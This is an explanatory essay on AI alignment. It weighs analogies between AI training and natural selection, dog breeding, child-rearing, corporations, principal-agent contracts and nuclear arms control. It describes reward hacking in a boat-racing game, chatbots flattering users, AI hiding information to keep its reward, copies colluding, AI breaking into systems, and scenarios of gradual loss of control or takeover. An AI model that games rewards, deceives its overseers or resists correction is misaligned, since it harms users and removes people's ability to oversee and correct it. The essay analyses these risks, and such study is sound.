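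Dense feedback narrows down the functions a network could learn, and Simplicia thinks that networks favour simple ones among those that remain. Her favourite example is a network trained on modular arithmetic, which works like a clock, so that nine plus five makes two. Researchers examined the network's inner workings and found a general method for adding numbers. Doomimir grants that a short program which does such sums correctly up to some enormous number will probably keep working beyond it. But he says this is a fact about one set of training examples, one set of tests and one way of searching for programs. It doesn't follow that a system trained on examples of good conduct will want what the people who chose the examples intended.

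He is right about that, and Simplicia doesn't claim otherwise. She thinks people can learn, case by case, which training leads to which behaviour, and choose their training accordingly. They disagree about how far this knowledge will extend before someone builds a dangerous system, and we can't learn that from beetles.

Doomimir's better objection is that developers follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. A model may then write a long answer and receive a single score for it, which is closer to the hen's situation. Simplicia replies that developers often limit how far the model can move from its pretrained state. They train it to maximise

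E[r(y)] − β Σ_y π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

Here r(y) is the score for an answer y, π(y) is the probability that the model now gives that answer, and π₀(y) is the probability before this stage of training. The number β sets how much the limit matters. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It becomes very large if the model often gives answers it would almost never have given before, so the penalty for a bizarre way of getting high scores will usually outweigh the gain in score. Simplicia concludes that a little reinforcement learning mostly steers a model among things a person might have written.

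This argument is good when developers do only a little reinforcement learning, but it gets weaker as they do more or reduce β. The penalty also does very little to prevent bad behaviour that is common in human writing, such as flattery, because the pretrained model was already quite likely to produce it.

### Tigers and pugs

A staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, speaking personally, used tigers to answer the breeding argument. An orange tiger is easy for people to see but well hidden from deer and other prey, which have trouble telling orange from green. Selection acted only on what prey noticed. Developers' tests may be similarly limited, and a model could pass all of them while having some glaring feature that nobody thought to check. The staff member added that breeders begin with a familiar animal whose variations are fairly predictable, while a neural network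 could turn out strange in many more ways.

Breeders' familiarity with their animals is a serious disanalogy. Dog breeders know roughly what can go wrong with the next litter because people have bred dogs for centuries, and nobody has comparable experience with kinds of AI that do not exist yet. The tiger is a weaker example because no breeder chose its coat, and a breeder who wanted a green tiger would have seen that it was orange.

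The same staff member also mentioned pugs, which are a fairer test. People bred them for flat faces and got breathing problems too. The breeders could hear the wheezing but kept breeding for flat faces because they liked them. So pugs mainly show what people will put up with to get a feature they want. Something similar can happen with chatbots. Users enjoy agreement, so a company that trains a model to be enjoyable may get one that goes along with a user's delusions. The company may know this and still be reluctant to make the model less enjoyable.

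### Is training more like growing up?

Breeding, like natural selection, can change a brain only through the genome, which is why Barnett and colleagues preferred to compare gradient descent with learning in a brain. The two also seem to use similar kinds of feedback. Brains constantly predict what they are about to see and hear, and adjust when they are wrong, somewhat as a language model does in pretraining. Brains also learn from reward. One well-supported idea is that they do this through temporal-difference learning, in which a brain keeps a running estimate of future reward and learns from each change in the estimate. Engineers use the same method to train AI systems.

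Researchers have also got useful ideas from the brain. They based part of the layout of image-processing networks on the visual system, and some game-playing programs store past experiences and learn from them again, which resembles something the hippocampus appears to do. Advances inspired by natural selection are harder to name. Researchers still disagree about whether brains do anything equivalent to gradient descent, but the comparison doesn't require the two methods to be identical.

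This comparison also undermines Doomimir's premise that human evolution is our only example of an optimisation process that produced a general intelligence. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that each baby's learning is another example. A newborn can't talk, plan or reason about physics, but after some years of learning, the child can do all three.

People disagree about how much of this is learned and how much is there from the start. In *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, CuriousApe11 (2023) asked people on a forum how the two processes compare. Byrnes answered that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm, including the brain's layout and its rewards, and that the algorithm learns the rest within a lifetime. He contrasted this with a view he associated with the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, in which learning within a lifetime plays a much smaller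 part. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to that view. If that view is right, a good upbringing mostly brings out what the genome has already prepared, and we should expect less from giving an AI something like an upbringing.

Even on Byrnes's view, a child's rewards come from evolution, and parents can't change them. They can praise a child for sharing and send her to her room for hitting, but they can't stop her from enjoying a successful lie or a rival's humiliation. Developers, like breeders, choose the reward themselves, and could in principle reward an AI for being more honest than any child. This gives some reason to expect training to work better than upbringing, though developers have less control when they use a learned reward function, as Pope acknowledged.

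A second difference supports the opposite conclusion. Children are born with drives that help their parents raise them, including a wish for company and approval and perhaps the beginnings of sympathy. A chimpanzee and a child could grow up in one house under the same rules and turn out very differently because they were born with different drives. A network starts with random parameters, so it has none of these helpful drives, but it also has no hunger for status or temper. It later absorbs traces of both kindness and cruelty from human writing. Methods that work on a child may therefore fail on a network, though a network may also lack some of the faults that make children difficult.

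Language models also learn differently from people, in several ways that Jacob Buckman lists in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. A language model trains on several orders of magnitude more text than any person will ever see. People can pick up a skill from an explanation or a few examples, while fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new data, needs a large dataset. A network's parameters change in one phase and stay fixed in another, but human learning has no such division. Training a network on one skill can also suddenly ruin another, whereas human skills fade slowly.

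The last of these matters most for AI safety. A child who takes up chess doesn't abruptly stop being honest, so parents can teach honesty early and expect some of it to last. Developers can't assume this, and they have to check the old lessons again after each new round of training. (Training a model on one narrow bad habit can also change its character much more widely, which seems to be rare in people.)

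Buckman draws a different conclusion from his list, that people have matched up the wrong processes. He thinks gradient descent corresponds to evolution, and in-context learning corresponds to human learning. In-context learning happens when a model picks up a task from the current conversation, without any change to its parameters. Like human learning, it is quick and needs only a few examples. Pretraining is slow, expensive and done in advance, like evolution.

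There is some mathematics behind this. Suppose that a parent has genes θ, that each of its offspring has genes θ + ε, where ε is a small random mutation, and that mutations average zero with variance σ² in every direction. Suppose also that offspring survive in proportion to their fitness f. For small mutations, f(θ + ε) is approximately f(θ) + ε · ∇f(θ), and the average change among the survivors is then approximately

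σ² ∇f(θ) / f(θ)

This is a step in the direction that increases fitness fastest, just as gradient descent takes a step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. But evolution moves in that direction only on average, by producing many offspring and losing most of them, while gradient descent calculates it. The formula also doesn't cover who decides what counts as fitness or loss, and that was Christiano's reason for preferring the comparison with breeding.

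Buckman himself raises the objection that a language model starts a conversation already knowing vastly more than a baby. This is a large problem for his mapping, because a newborn has to learn its language and most of its habits, while a model begins its first conversation with both. Pretraining seems to provide much of what humans get from evolution and much of what they get from childhood, so neither comparison fully covers it.

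### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution mainly designs learners and that human learning is the more useful comparison. But he thinks the worry about human evolution still applies, and he explains why with a story about an imaginary demigod called Ev.

Ev lives on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to design humans that will be good at spreading their genes. She gives them brains that can learn about the world during their lives. Then she works out what the brains should find rewarding. She doesn't want her humans to get hurt, so she gives them injury detectors and makes injury painful. She wants them to eat sugary food, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes sweet things pleasant, especially when they are hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, fixes some problems, and then leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

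Much of what people do today seems puzzling as a product of natural selection. They care intensely about tattoos and about where Jupiter is in the sky. They have invented ice cream and cola, and they satisfy the urge to explore their surroundings by playing video games indoors. Some have started to alter their evolved traits, taking Ozempic because they dislike their appetite or Adderall because they dislike how their attention works.

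In Byrnes's comparison, Ev represents AI programmers, learning within a lifetime represents training, and human adults represent the finished AI systems. Pressing go represents letting those systems act on their own and invent new technology without people understanding the details. He concludes that even programmers who design an AI's rewards carefully should expect to be surprised by what it ends up caring about.

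The story avoids several objections to the argument from evolution. Ev has intentions, so nobody can object that there was no designer whose intentions could fail. She designs rewards rather than finished minds, which is how Pope says we should think of the genome. Ev is invented, but people really do play video games and take Ozempic, so the story contains some evidence about what happens when creatures with sensible rewards get new options.

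Ev is an unusually careless designer, though. She tests her humans in one place and never checks them again, even when they begin to farm. AI developers can keep checking and retraining a system for as long as it accepts this and they still understand what it is doing. Ev's humans also knew nothing about genes, whereas a language model is trained on plenty of text about human values. Pope pointed out the same difference for natural selection.

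It is also debatable how surprised Ev should be. Simplicia thinks that aliens who studied our ancestors could have predicted that civilised humans would care about sex, sugar and fun rather than gene frequencies. Doomimir agrees that sane aliens could have, but adds that they could also predict what today's chatbots will really care about, and that this would be a list of things with no names in human language. Byrnes grants that we have the benefit of hindsight, but says that Ev could not have foreseen the details. She might have guessed that people would make very sweet food, but not that they would make cola.

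Whether this is dangerous depends on how much the details matter. Ev could probably tolerate her humans drinking cola, but if she needed them never to edit their own drives, a single oversight would defeat her. The story is therefore most worrying for a plan that relies on getting an AI's rewards right once and then releasing it, and much less worrying for one in which people watch a moderately capable system and can still correct it.

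Byrnes was also thinking of the kinds of AI he expects, which learn more like brains do. The story fits language models less well, because they get most of their abilities from predicting human writing and nobody gave them anything like a detector for sweetness. It would fit better if developers relied mainly on rewards and let their systems keep learning from their own experience.

### Four processes side by side

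The following comparison leaves out a lot, but it covers the differences that people in this debate argue about most.

| Process | What changes | Who sets the standard or reward | How dense the feedback is | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The genes common in a population | Nobody | Very sparse: survival and number of young | Genes. Most of what an animal learns disappears when it dies |
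| Selective breeding | The genes common in a population | The breeder, within the limits of what can survive | Sparse: which animals get to breed | Genes. The young have to learn their training afresh |
| Human learning | The connections in one brain | Evolution sets the basic rewards; other people influence when they arrive | Dense: constant prediction, with frequent pleasure and pain | Skills and habits, for life. Other people get them only through teaching and culture |
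| Gradient descent | Every parameter of one network | Developers, often through a learned reward function | Very dense in pretraining, often sparse in reinforcement learning | The parameters, which developers can copy exactly. What a model picks up in a conversation usually disappears |

Pope's argument in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* is based on the entries on carry-over, which describe an advantage that AI has and no animal does. A teacher can't copy what she knows into her pupils, but a company can run thousands of copies of a trained network. Any fault in the network is copied too, so a flaw that would make one dog dangerous could appear in all the copies at once.

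No row in the table matches gradient descent in every column. Human learning is closest in what changes and how dense the feedback is, and breeding is closest in who sets the reward, so the better comparison depends on the question.

Human learning is the first comparison to consider for how thoroughly training can instil a habit, because upbringing, like AI training, shapes the same system that will later act. Breeding is more useful for asking what happens when people reward the behaviour they can see, and its long record includes both the friendly dogs and the bullying hens. It is also better evidence than human evolution about whether a creature can be made to accept correction, since people bred dogs partly for that. Ev's humans are a closer match than dogs for an AI that will act alone for a long time and invent things, because no dog has ever changed its world very much.

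Children are the better comparison for what happens when a learner overtakes its teachers. Many grow up stronger and cleverer than their parents, and most of those don't turn on their parents. This is mildly encouraging, but inborn affection may explain much of it, and no child becomes more powerful than everyone else put together.

Natural selection is still the best comparison when nobody chooses which systems spread. If AI systems could copy themselves and compete for computing power, the ones that spread fastest would become common whether or not anyone wanted them to.

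These processes can also be combined. A company might train ten models by gradient descent, with dense feedback throughout, and then release whichever does best on a safety test. That last step is a form of breeding, and its feedback is as sparse as an egg count. The winner may be the safest of the ten or only the best at passing the test, so the company would learn more from a second test that it didn't use to choose the model.

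## What do companies and bureaucracies tell us about advanced AI?

People build organisations for particular purposes and often struggle to keep them to those purposes. Some organisations also become far more powerful than any one person. This makes companies and government departments a tempting analogy for AI, and people have drawn at least three conclusions from it.

- Companies already pursue goals that none of their members holds, so AI systems may do the same.
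- Societies live with powerful companies, so they can probably live with powerful AI.
- Companies think no faster than their members and often no better, so they are a poor guide to machines that would.

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, observes in *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation* that people who agree that companies are a kind of misaligned superintelligence tend to split along political lines over what follows. Some decide that companies themselves need much tighter control.

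### Goals that nobody holds

The science-fiction writer Charles Stross makes the same point as Cotra's Coca-Cola remark at greater length in a 2017 talk, *Dude, you broke the Future!*, where he calls companies "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as brewing beer or making electric cars, and all share an implicit goal of bringing in revenue. A company usually makes money by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it does so by changing its surroundings, as when carmakers lobby for laws that favour cars over buses and trams.

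Stross is describing a kind of selection. A company that stops making money goes bankrupt or is bought by a bigger one, so the survivors tend to be good at making money, whatever their staff care about. Something similar could happen to AI if developers drop the models that earn little and build on the ones that earn a lot. That would be a reason to expect future models to please paying customers, but we can't infer from it whether a single network will acquire a goal of its own.

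A company's members also have wishes, unlike the units of a neural network, and the company can depart from those wishes because its rules, bonuses and committees combine them badly. The Coca-Cola comparison therefore fits a large group of AI systems dividing up a job better than it fits one model.

### How clever is a company?

Yudkowsky thinks the comparison fails for a different reason. In *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, he grants that companies far outdo individuals at work that many people can share, such as designing an airliner. But he thinks a company the size of Microsoft would have lost a game of Go to the world champion in 2010. It could have let its best player choose the moves, but it probably would not have played much better than that player.

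Making a company larger does little to improve its best Go player. If skill at Go followed a bell curve, the best of 100,000 employees would be about 4.4 standard deviations above the average. The best of a million would be about 4.9, a gain of only half a standard deviation from ten times as many people.

Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that companies often seem worse at it than their own chief executives. Being larger also doesn't make companies think faster, since a thousand people don't think a thought a thousand times faster than one person. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent?* makes a similar point using the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between superintelligence that comes from speed, from better thinking and from combining many minds. Companies come closest to the last kind, though Bostrom reserves the term "superintelligence"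 for groups much more capable than any that exist.

This is a good objection to the claim that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than a company. It matters less for AI systems that are only about as capable as people, and it doesn't affect the more modest use of the comparison to learn how delegation goes wrong.

### Paying for half the job

Economists describe a principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as an employer, relies on an agent, such as a worker, who has different interests and knows things the principal does not. The worker may hide how hard the job is or how much effort went into it. AI engineers use "agent" differently, to mean a system that can take actions by itself.

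The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with more than one duty. This example applies their reasoning to invented numbers. A warehouse worker has ten hours a day and spends p hours packing orders and c hours checking them for mistakes, so p + c = 10. Suppose the day's work is worth 8pc pounds to the employer. The formula multiplies the hours because customers send back unchecked orders, and there is nothing to check unless somebody packs. The best split is five hours of each, which is worth 8 × 5 × 5 = £200.

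The employer can count parcels but can't see how carefully anyone checks them, so she adds a bonus of £1 for each hour's worth of packing. A worker who cares only about money packs for ten hours, and the day's work is worth 8 × 10 × 0, or nothing. Raising the bonus to £5 would cost her more for the same result. If she finds a way to measure checking and pays 90p an hour for it, the worker still packs all day, because packing pays better. She has to pay the same rate for both tasks to give the worker no reason to neglect either. If she can't measure checking at all, she may do best to drop the bonus and pay a flat salary, since the worker then loses nothing by following instructions.

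Reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the training measure without doing the intended task, often has the same structure. In 2016 OpenAI rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to score highly by circling the targets that gave points, and it never finished the race. It spent all of its limited time on scoring points, which corresponds to packing, and none on finishing the race, which corresponds to checking.

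This part of the economic model applies to AI because it depends only on a limited resource and a measure that covers part of the job. Other parts of the model are about people.

| | A worker | An AI system in training |
|---|---|---|
| What the reward does | Offers something the worker already wants | Changes the system so that it repeats what scored well |
| Outside options | Can take another job, so the employer has to offer enough | Has no other job to take |
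| Enforcement | Courts uphold the contract | The developer can retrain or delete the system, if it can't prevent this |

These differences affect which remedies work. A flat salary works for the warehouse because the worker already knows how to check orders, but a network that got the same reward whatever it did would learn nothing from it. The nearest equivalent to a flat salary is probably the limit developers place on how far reinforcement learning can move a model from its pretrained state, which weakens the reward's influence without removing it.

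Another standard remedy is to sell the project to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) explain in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that an agent who pays a lump sum and keeps all the returns has every reason to do the work well, if the agent can afford the price and doesn't mind the risk. It is hard to see how this would apply to a language model, which has no savings and no use for the returns.

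The principal can also be a language model. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the principal-agent problem to models that delegate work to other models. The delegating model may not know everything the others know, and they may have different goals, so the result can differ from what the person at the top intended.

### Does economics rule out an AI catastrophe?

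Christiano has described a way AI could go badly without a sudden takeover. Machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure, but the measures gradually become worse indicators of what people care about. AI systems working for the police might reduce complaints while giving the public a false sense of security. Some systems would also seek influence for themselves, and people would eventually lose control.

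Robin Hanson replied in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that this doesn't fit what economists know about agents. An agent whose knowledge or actions are hidden can earn an "agency rent", a gain beyond the pay needed to get the work done. Hanson finds it plausible that these rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. People who delegated twice as much would then lose twice as much but still gain overall. Economists' models tend to produce modest losses even though they usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and so as clever as an agent could be.

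Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to run the kingdom. He suspects that the child would do better with more capable agents, and he doubts that the most capable ones would do the most harm.

Some child monarchs have lost their thrones to the adults who governed for them, and others have not. Edward V of England was twelve in 1483 when his uncle and protector took the throne from him. Louis XIV became king of France at four, had a very capable chief minister, and kept his throne for 72 years. These cases don't tell us how often child monarchs lose their thrones, but they suggest that the outcome depends on who can stop the agent as well as on how clever the agent is.

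The researcher Stuart Armstrong points out in *And the AI would have got away with it too* that people who manage other people's money sometimes steal it when they can get away with it. He says Hanson's argument depends entirely on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI systems from abusing their position, and he doesn't think we can count on that.

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson looked into the dispute more thoroughly in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), searching the literature and consulting several economists. They also asked Christiano whether his story required enormous agency rents. He said no, because AI systems might earn ordinary rents and use them to build influence, and most of the harm would come later. If a worker spends her wages on a gun and shoots her employer, economists would not count the harm as an agency rent, because their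 models cover how much agents gain and not what they do with it afterwards.

Carlier and Davidson also considered the more traditional worry that a capable system will do something catastrophic that its designers never thought of. Nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. They would show modest losses whether or not AI systems could surprise their designers, so finding modest losses is almost no evidence on this question. A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions, but their results followed so directly from their assumptions that Carlier and Davidson thought little could be learned from them.

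They found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. This weakens Hanson's remark that economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, because hardly anyone seems to have examined that case. A small change in the assumptions can also reverse the results.

Hanson objected that people could make this complaint about any theory. He pointed out that supply and demand is useful even though its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, and that people in ordinary working relationships are also unaware of plenty. He said his claim was that anyone who thinks AI is radically different from other agents has to argue for that view, and he denied having said that the literature is strong evidence against high rents.

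He is right about ordinary life, where patients know much less than their surgeons and usually benefit from their care. But surgeons can lose their licences, their colleagues watch them work and courts can punish them. Armstrong doubts we will have such checks on AI. Carlier and Davidson think courts could still enforce contracts while AI systems are about as clever as people, or if other powerful AI systems helped. They add that people would soon stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. One commenter reasonably doubted this, since people might not notice the problem in time.

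The literature does help identify what makes agents hard to manage. Hanson's list includes hidden actions, noisy information about results, and agents who can easily coordinate with one another. Carlier and Davidson add complex tasks, but note that competition reduces rents and that AI systems may compete fiercely because they are easy to copy. They first wrote that the theory confirms AI agents will earn some rents, then changed this to "could" after a commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that competition might remove them. So the economics leaves open whether AI systems could gain much at our expense.

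### Contracts with gaps

Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, use economics for a different purpose, comparing a reward function with a contract. An ideal contract would state what the agent gets for every action in every possible situation, but nobody can write one. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 has gaps. The parties presumably don't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop, and the buyer doesn't mean to pay for rotten peas.

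Several reasons for these gaps have close parallels in AI. People cannot think of every situation, and working out the details takes time and money. A court can't enforce a term about something it can't verify, just as a developer can't reward something that no known method can teach or measure. People sometimes leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that faulty reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable, so researchers should look for designs that work tolerably well despite them.

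The parallel is weaker for bargaining. A seller may keep quiet about a defect to get a better price, but nobody negotiates a reward function with the network it will train. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think similar behavior could still arise later, if a capable system predicts that its developers will rewrite its reward and withholds information to keep the one it has.

Their most useful observation is that human contracts work because courts, customs and common sense supply the missing terms. A buyer of peas, for example, rarely has to say that they should be edible. They suggest building AI that can fill gaps in the same way. This looks much more feasible than it did in 2018, because language models are trained on so much text about what people normally mean. The boat-racing system had no information that the aim of a race is to finish, whereas a modern chatbot can explain this at length.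 The chatbot might still go round in circles, though, if that were all its training rewarded.

### Are large models more like libraries?

The arguments so far treat an AI system as something that acts for somebody. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) think this is the wrong way to look at large models. They compare the models with libraries, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know.

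A market price condenses information about who wants something and what it costs to make, so a buyer can act on the price without knowing any of that. A bureaucracy sorts millions of people into a few categories so that officials can deal with them. Both leave out most of the detail. A large language model similarly condenses an enormous body of writing and can rearrange it on request. Farrell and colleagues say that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants through a machine.

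This comparison raises different questions from the others. One is whether models will make culture more uniform, because they are most accurate about whatever was common in their training data. Another is who gains from the details that a summary leaves out. Farrell and Cosma Shalizi discuss the second question in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), using the grain trade in nineteenth-century Chicago. Grain came in standard grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix in just enough good grain to lift poor grain into a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how.

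They give a similar example from the Chinese government, which has rewarded provincial officials for economic growth. The officials responded by manipulating the statistics. If their superiors start relying on reports written by language models, Farrell and Shalizi expect the officials to manipulate the documents that the models read.

These are good reasons to study bureaucracies when AI becomes part of one. But Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that more data and computing power won't change this. They allow that some future system might be an agent, but Farrell and Shalizi call it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

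The AI agents of 2026 are a hard test for this view because, unlike a library catalogue, they work toward a goal over many steps. Software gives a language model the goal, then repeatedly carries out the actions the model proposes and shows it the results. The agents doing research at Anthropic work this way, as did the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face.

Farrell and Shalizi could answer that people set these agents to work and that the model inside still does what it was trained to do, which is produce text. They also cite evidence that models become less coherent the longer they reason, which one would not expect of a single-minded agent. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) take a middle position in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, where they define an "agentic tool" as a system that can pursue goals with some independence while people still determine its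 objectives and the conditions of its use. This definition fits most of the work at Anthropic well enough, but it is less apt for a break-in that the developers did not intend.

A system can be both a social technology and an agent. A bureaucracy processes information, but it also collects taxes and fights wars. So even if a large model resembles a bureaucracy, that is no reason to think it can't do harm by acting.

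### Microsoft and the middle ground

Barnett and his co-authors at Mechanize draw a more reassuring lesson from organisations. Yudkowsky and Soares say that developers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Before a certain point the system is too weak to resist correction, and after it the system could kill everyone, so whatever makes it safe must already work by then. Barnett and his colleagues reply that there is a wide range between those two conditions, and that Microsoft falls within it. Nobody could simply switch Microsoft off, but it could not easily take over the world either. They expect AI systems to pass through the same range, where people will be able to notice problems and fix them.

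They add that language models have become much more controllable since the first GPT model, because OpenAI released models, found their faults and corrected them in later versions. Yudkowsky and Soares instead compare gradual progress to people trying to enslave young dragons. They say the dragons' speed of growth would hardly matter, since the adults would roast their owners anyway. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so they can't show whether slow growth would help. The same objection applies to one of their own examples, in which people use genetic engineering to make each generation cleverer, so Microsoft, a real company, is better evidence.

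Microsoft shows that something can be too powerful to switch off and too weak to take over. It has been in that position for decades, but that doesn't show how long AI systems will stay there. The company's history also gives some idea of what it is like to correct something that powerful. In 2000 an American judge ordered Microsoft to split in two for abusing its monopoly. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the company reached a settlement with the government. The process was slow and achieved less than the judge wanted, but Microsoft's managers took part in it and accepted the result.

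### Staff who can say no

Microsoft's managers, like those of other companies, had personal reasons to obey the courts. Yudkowsky points out that an executive may pass up a profitable crime for fear of prison. If a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, most of the benefit would go to the shareholders, while the people who arranged it would take the risk. Employees also have consciences and families. Even the staff of tobacco companies, who go along with a great deal of harm, would object to a plan that killed everyone, themselves included.

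AI systems have no such personal stake unless their training gives them something like one. Developers can try to train a model to refuse harmful orders and report wrongdoing, and they may succeed. But copies of a model share its weights, and therefore its faults.

Suppose a fraud needs the help of ten employees, and each has a 20 percent chance of refusing or telling someone. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten go along with it is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If ten copies of one model do the work and always decide alike, the chance is 80 percent. Real employees influence one another, and copies in different situations won't always decide alike, so the true difference is probably smaller. Shared weights can also help, because if developers manage to make one copy refuse reliably, the others probably will too.

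Copying also lets an organisation grow faster. Microsoft has to find and train each new engineer, whereas an AI company can run another thousand copies of a model as soon as it has the computers. Carlier and Davidson's point about competition may be less reassuring than it sounds, because copies of one model might cooperate instead of competing to offer the best terms.

The people who restrain a company think as fast as the people who run it, but an advanced AI system might work much faster than the people overseeing it. If it worked 50 times as fast as a person, a committee that reviewed its work once a month would face, at every meeting, work that would take a person more than four years. Other AI systems could do some of the reviewing, but copies of the same model might miss the same things.

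Companies may become less like the ones we know. Stross observed that companies keep each employee only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently. A company that replaces most of its staff with copies of one model loses most of the people who might have refused an order or called a journalist.

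## What can nuclear weapons and other technologies teach about governing AI?

If AI companies lose the employees who might have refused an order, outside rules will matter more. People who design such rules often start with the example of nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from the nuclear age, and shows that they compare quite different things.

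Some writers compare AI with nuclear weapons because both might cause a global catastrophe. Others compare the rivalry between the United States and China with the Cold War arms race, or study how countries that distrusted each other checked compliance with treaties. Many discuss the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model for an international AI body. Its inspectors look for signs that a country is diverting nuclear material to weapons.

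Critics of the nuclear analogy point to many differences. AI is useful in almost every industry, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose. Private companies build most AI, but governments controlled nuclear technology from early on. Software is hard to detect and easy to copy, and it changes faster than international bodies do. AI has also had no equivalent of Hiroshima, which left little doubt about what the bomb could do. Even scholars who use the analogy tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, although military uses of AI could start one.

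### What the analogy is for

Hatz accepts these differences, but thinks critics overlook uses of the analogy that don't require the two cases to be very similar. One such use is borrowing concepts, such as mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could attack the other without suffering a devastating attack in return. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted this into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each power can sabotage the other's AI projects and so deter it from trying to build a superintelligence alone. Other researchers combined a model of arms races with models of patent races, and found that investing in safety can increase overall risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

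The concept of deterrence may not fit AI. Nuclear deterrence relied on each side being able to tell when the other had attacked. To deter a rival from building a superintelligence, a country would have to know that the rival was getting close, and nobody knows what that would look like from outside.

The nuclear age also provides warnings. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan because, one work in the review concludes, it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. If so, rivals would probably reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a different warning from the Manhattan Project, which lost secrets to Soviet spies despite heavy security. He argues that AI developers should not postpone safety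 research in the hope that secrecy will give them time for it just before they build powerful AI.

Hatz is right that such lessons don't need a close overall match, but the cases do need to match in whatever produced the outcome. The lesson from the Baruch Plan is about how governments react when a rival proposes a deal that would preserve its own advantage, and governments would negotiate over AI too. The physical differences between uranium and AI models don't affect this lesson, but it does depend on the plan having failed for that reason. Historians also mention excessive secrecy, domestic politics and worries about sovereignty, and we can't tell from a single failed plan which of these mattered most.

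The remaining use of the comparison is to make bold proposals easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, serious people considered handing control of nuclear technology to an international organisation, which makes a similar idea for AI harder to dismiss as absurd. This is a fair point about what politicians might consider, but it is no evidence that the idea would work. Hatz also counts it as a lesson when researchers discover that a nuclear policy would not suit AI. That is a benefit of making the comparison, although what they learn comes mostly from studying AI.

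Some of the works draw on nuclear power instead of weapons. They recommend, for example, that AI developers should have to show that certain risks are below a fixed threshold before they proceed, as the operators of nuclear plants do. This borrows a procedure and makes no prediction about AI, so it can work even if reactors and AI systems have nothing in common. But engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of many similar pumps, and nobody has a comparable record of AI systems deceiving their overseers, so developers could adopt the rule and still have no good way to estimate the risk.

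### Can inspectors count chips as they count uranium?

Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and producing either requires large, expensive plants. IAEA inspectors therefore check how much material a site has received, sent out and still has. For highly enriched uranium, the threshold is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb.

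Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips. Girish Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that these chips give governments a way to control AI that data and algorithms do not, because chips are physical objects and only a few companies can make them. Mauricio Baker, whose work is also in the review, studied how countries have verified nuclear treaties. He thinks verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable, provided countries focus on hardware and develop the methods in advance.

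A rough calculation helps to show how far the comparison holds. The number of chips that a training run needs is

N = C / (r × t)

where C is the total number of arithmetic operations, r is the number of useful operations that one chip performs each second, and t is the length of the run in seconds. Suppose that a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train and that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ a second. For a run of 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, N is about 32,000. That many chips would fill a large building and use tens of megawatts of electricity, so the project would be hard to hide.

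But the number of chips needed can fall. A developer willing to wait a year would need only about 8,000. If better training methods halved the required computation every year, then after three years 4,000 chips could do the job in 90 days. Physics sets the amount of uranium a bomb needs much more firmly, and taking longer to build the bomb doesn't reduce it. As the number of chips needed fell, inspectors would have to keep lowering their threshold and would end up monitoring more and more ordinary data centres.

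Inspectors would also have to work out what the chips were doing. Most nuclear power stations use uranium with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 percent, so inspectors can learn a lot by measuring a sample. But a chip training a dangerous model looks the same as one forecasting the weather. One study in the review draws on a nuclear missile treaty to argue that engineers should make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart. Until they do, inspectors would need records of what a data centre had run, which its owner may regard as trade secrets.

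Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two other limits: chips give off no radiation, which makes them harder to detect, and the release of a trained model has no nuclear parallel. A thief can copy a model and leave the original and all the chips in place, so inspecting the chips would not reveal the theft in the way that checking uranium accounts can reveal missing material. The parameters of Llama 3.1 405B would fit on a portable drive, and running such a model requires a tiny fraction of the chips used to train it.

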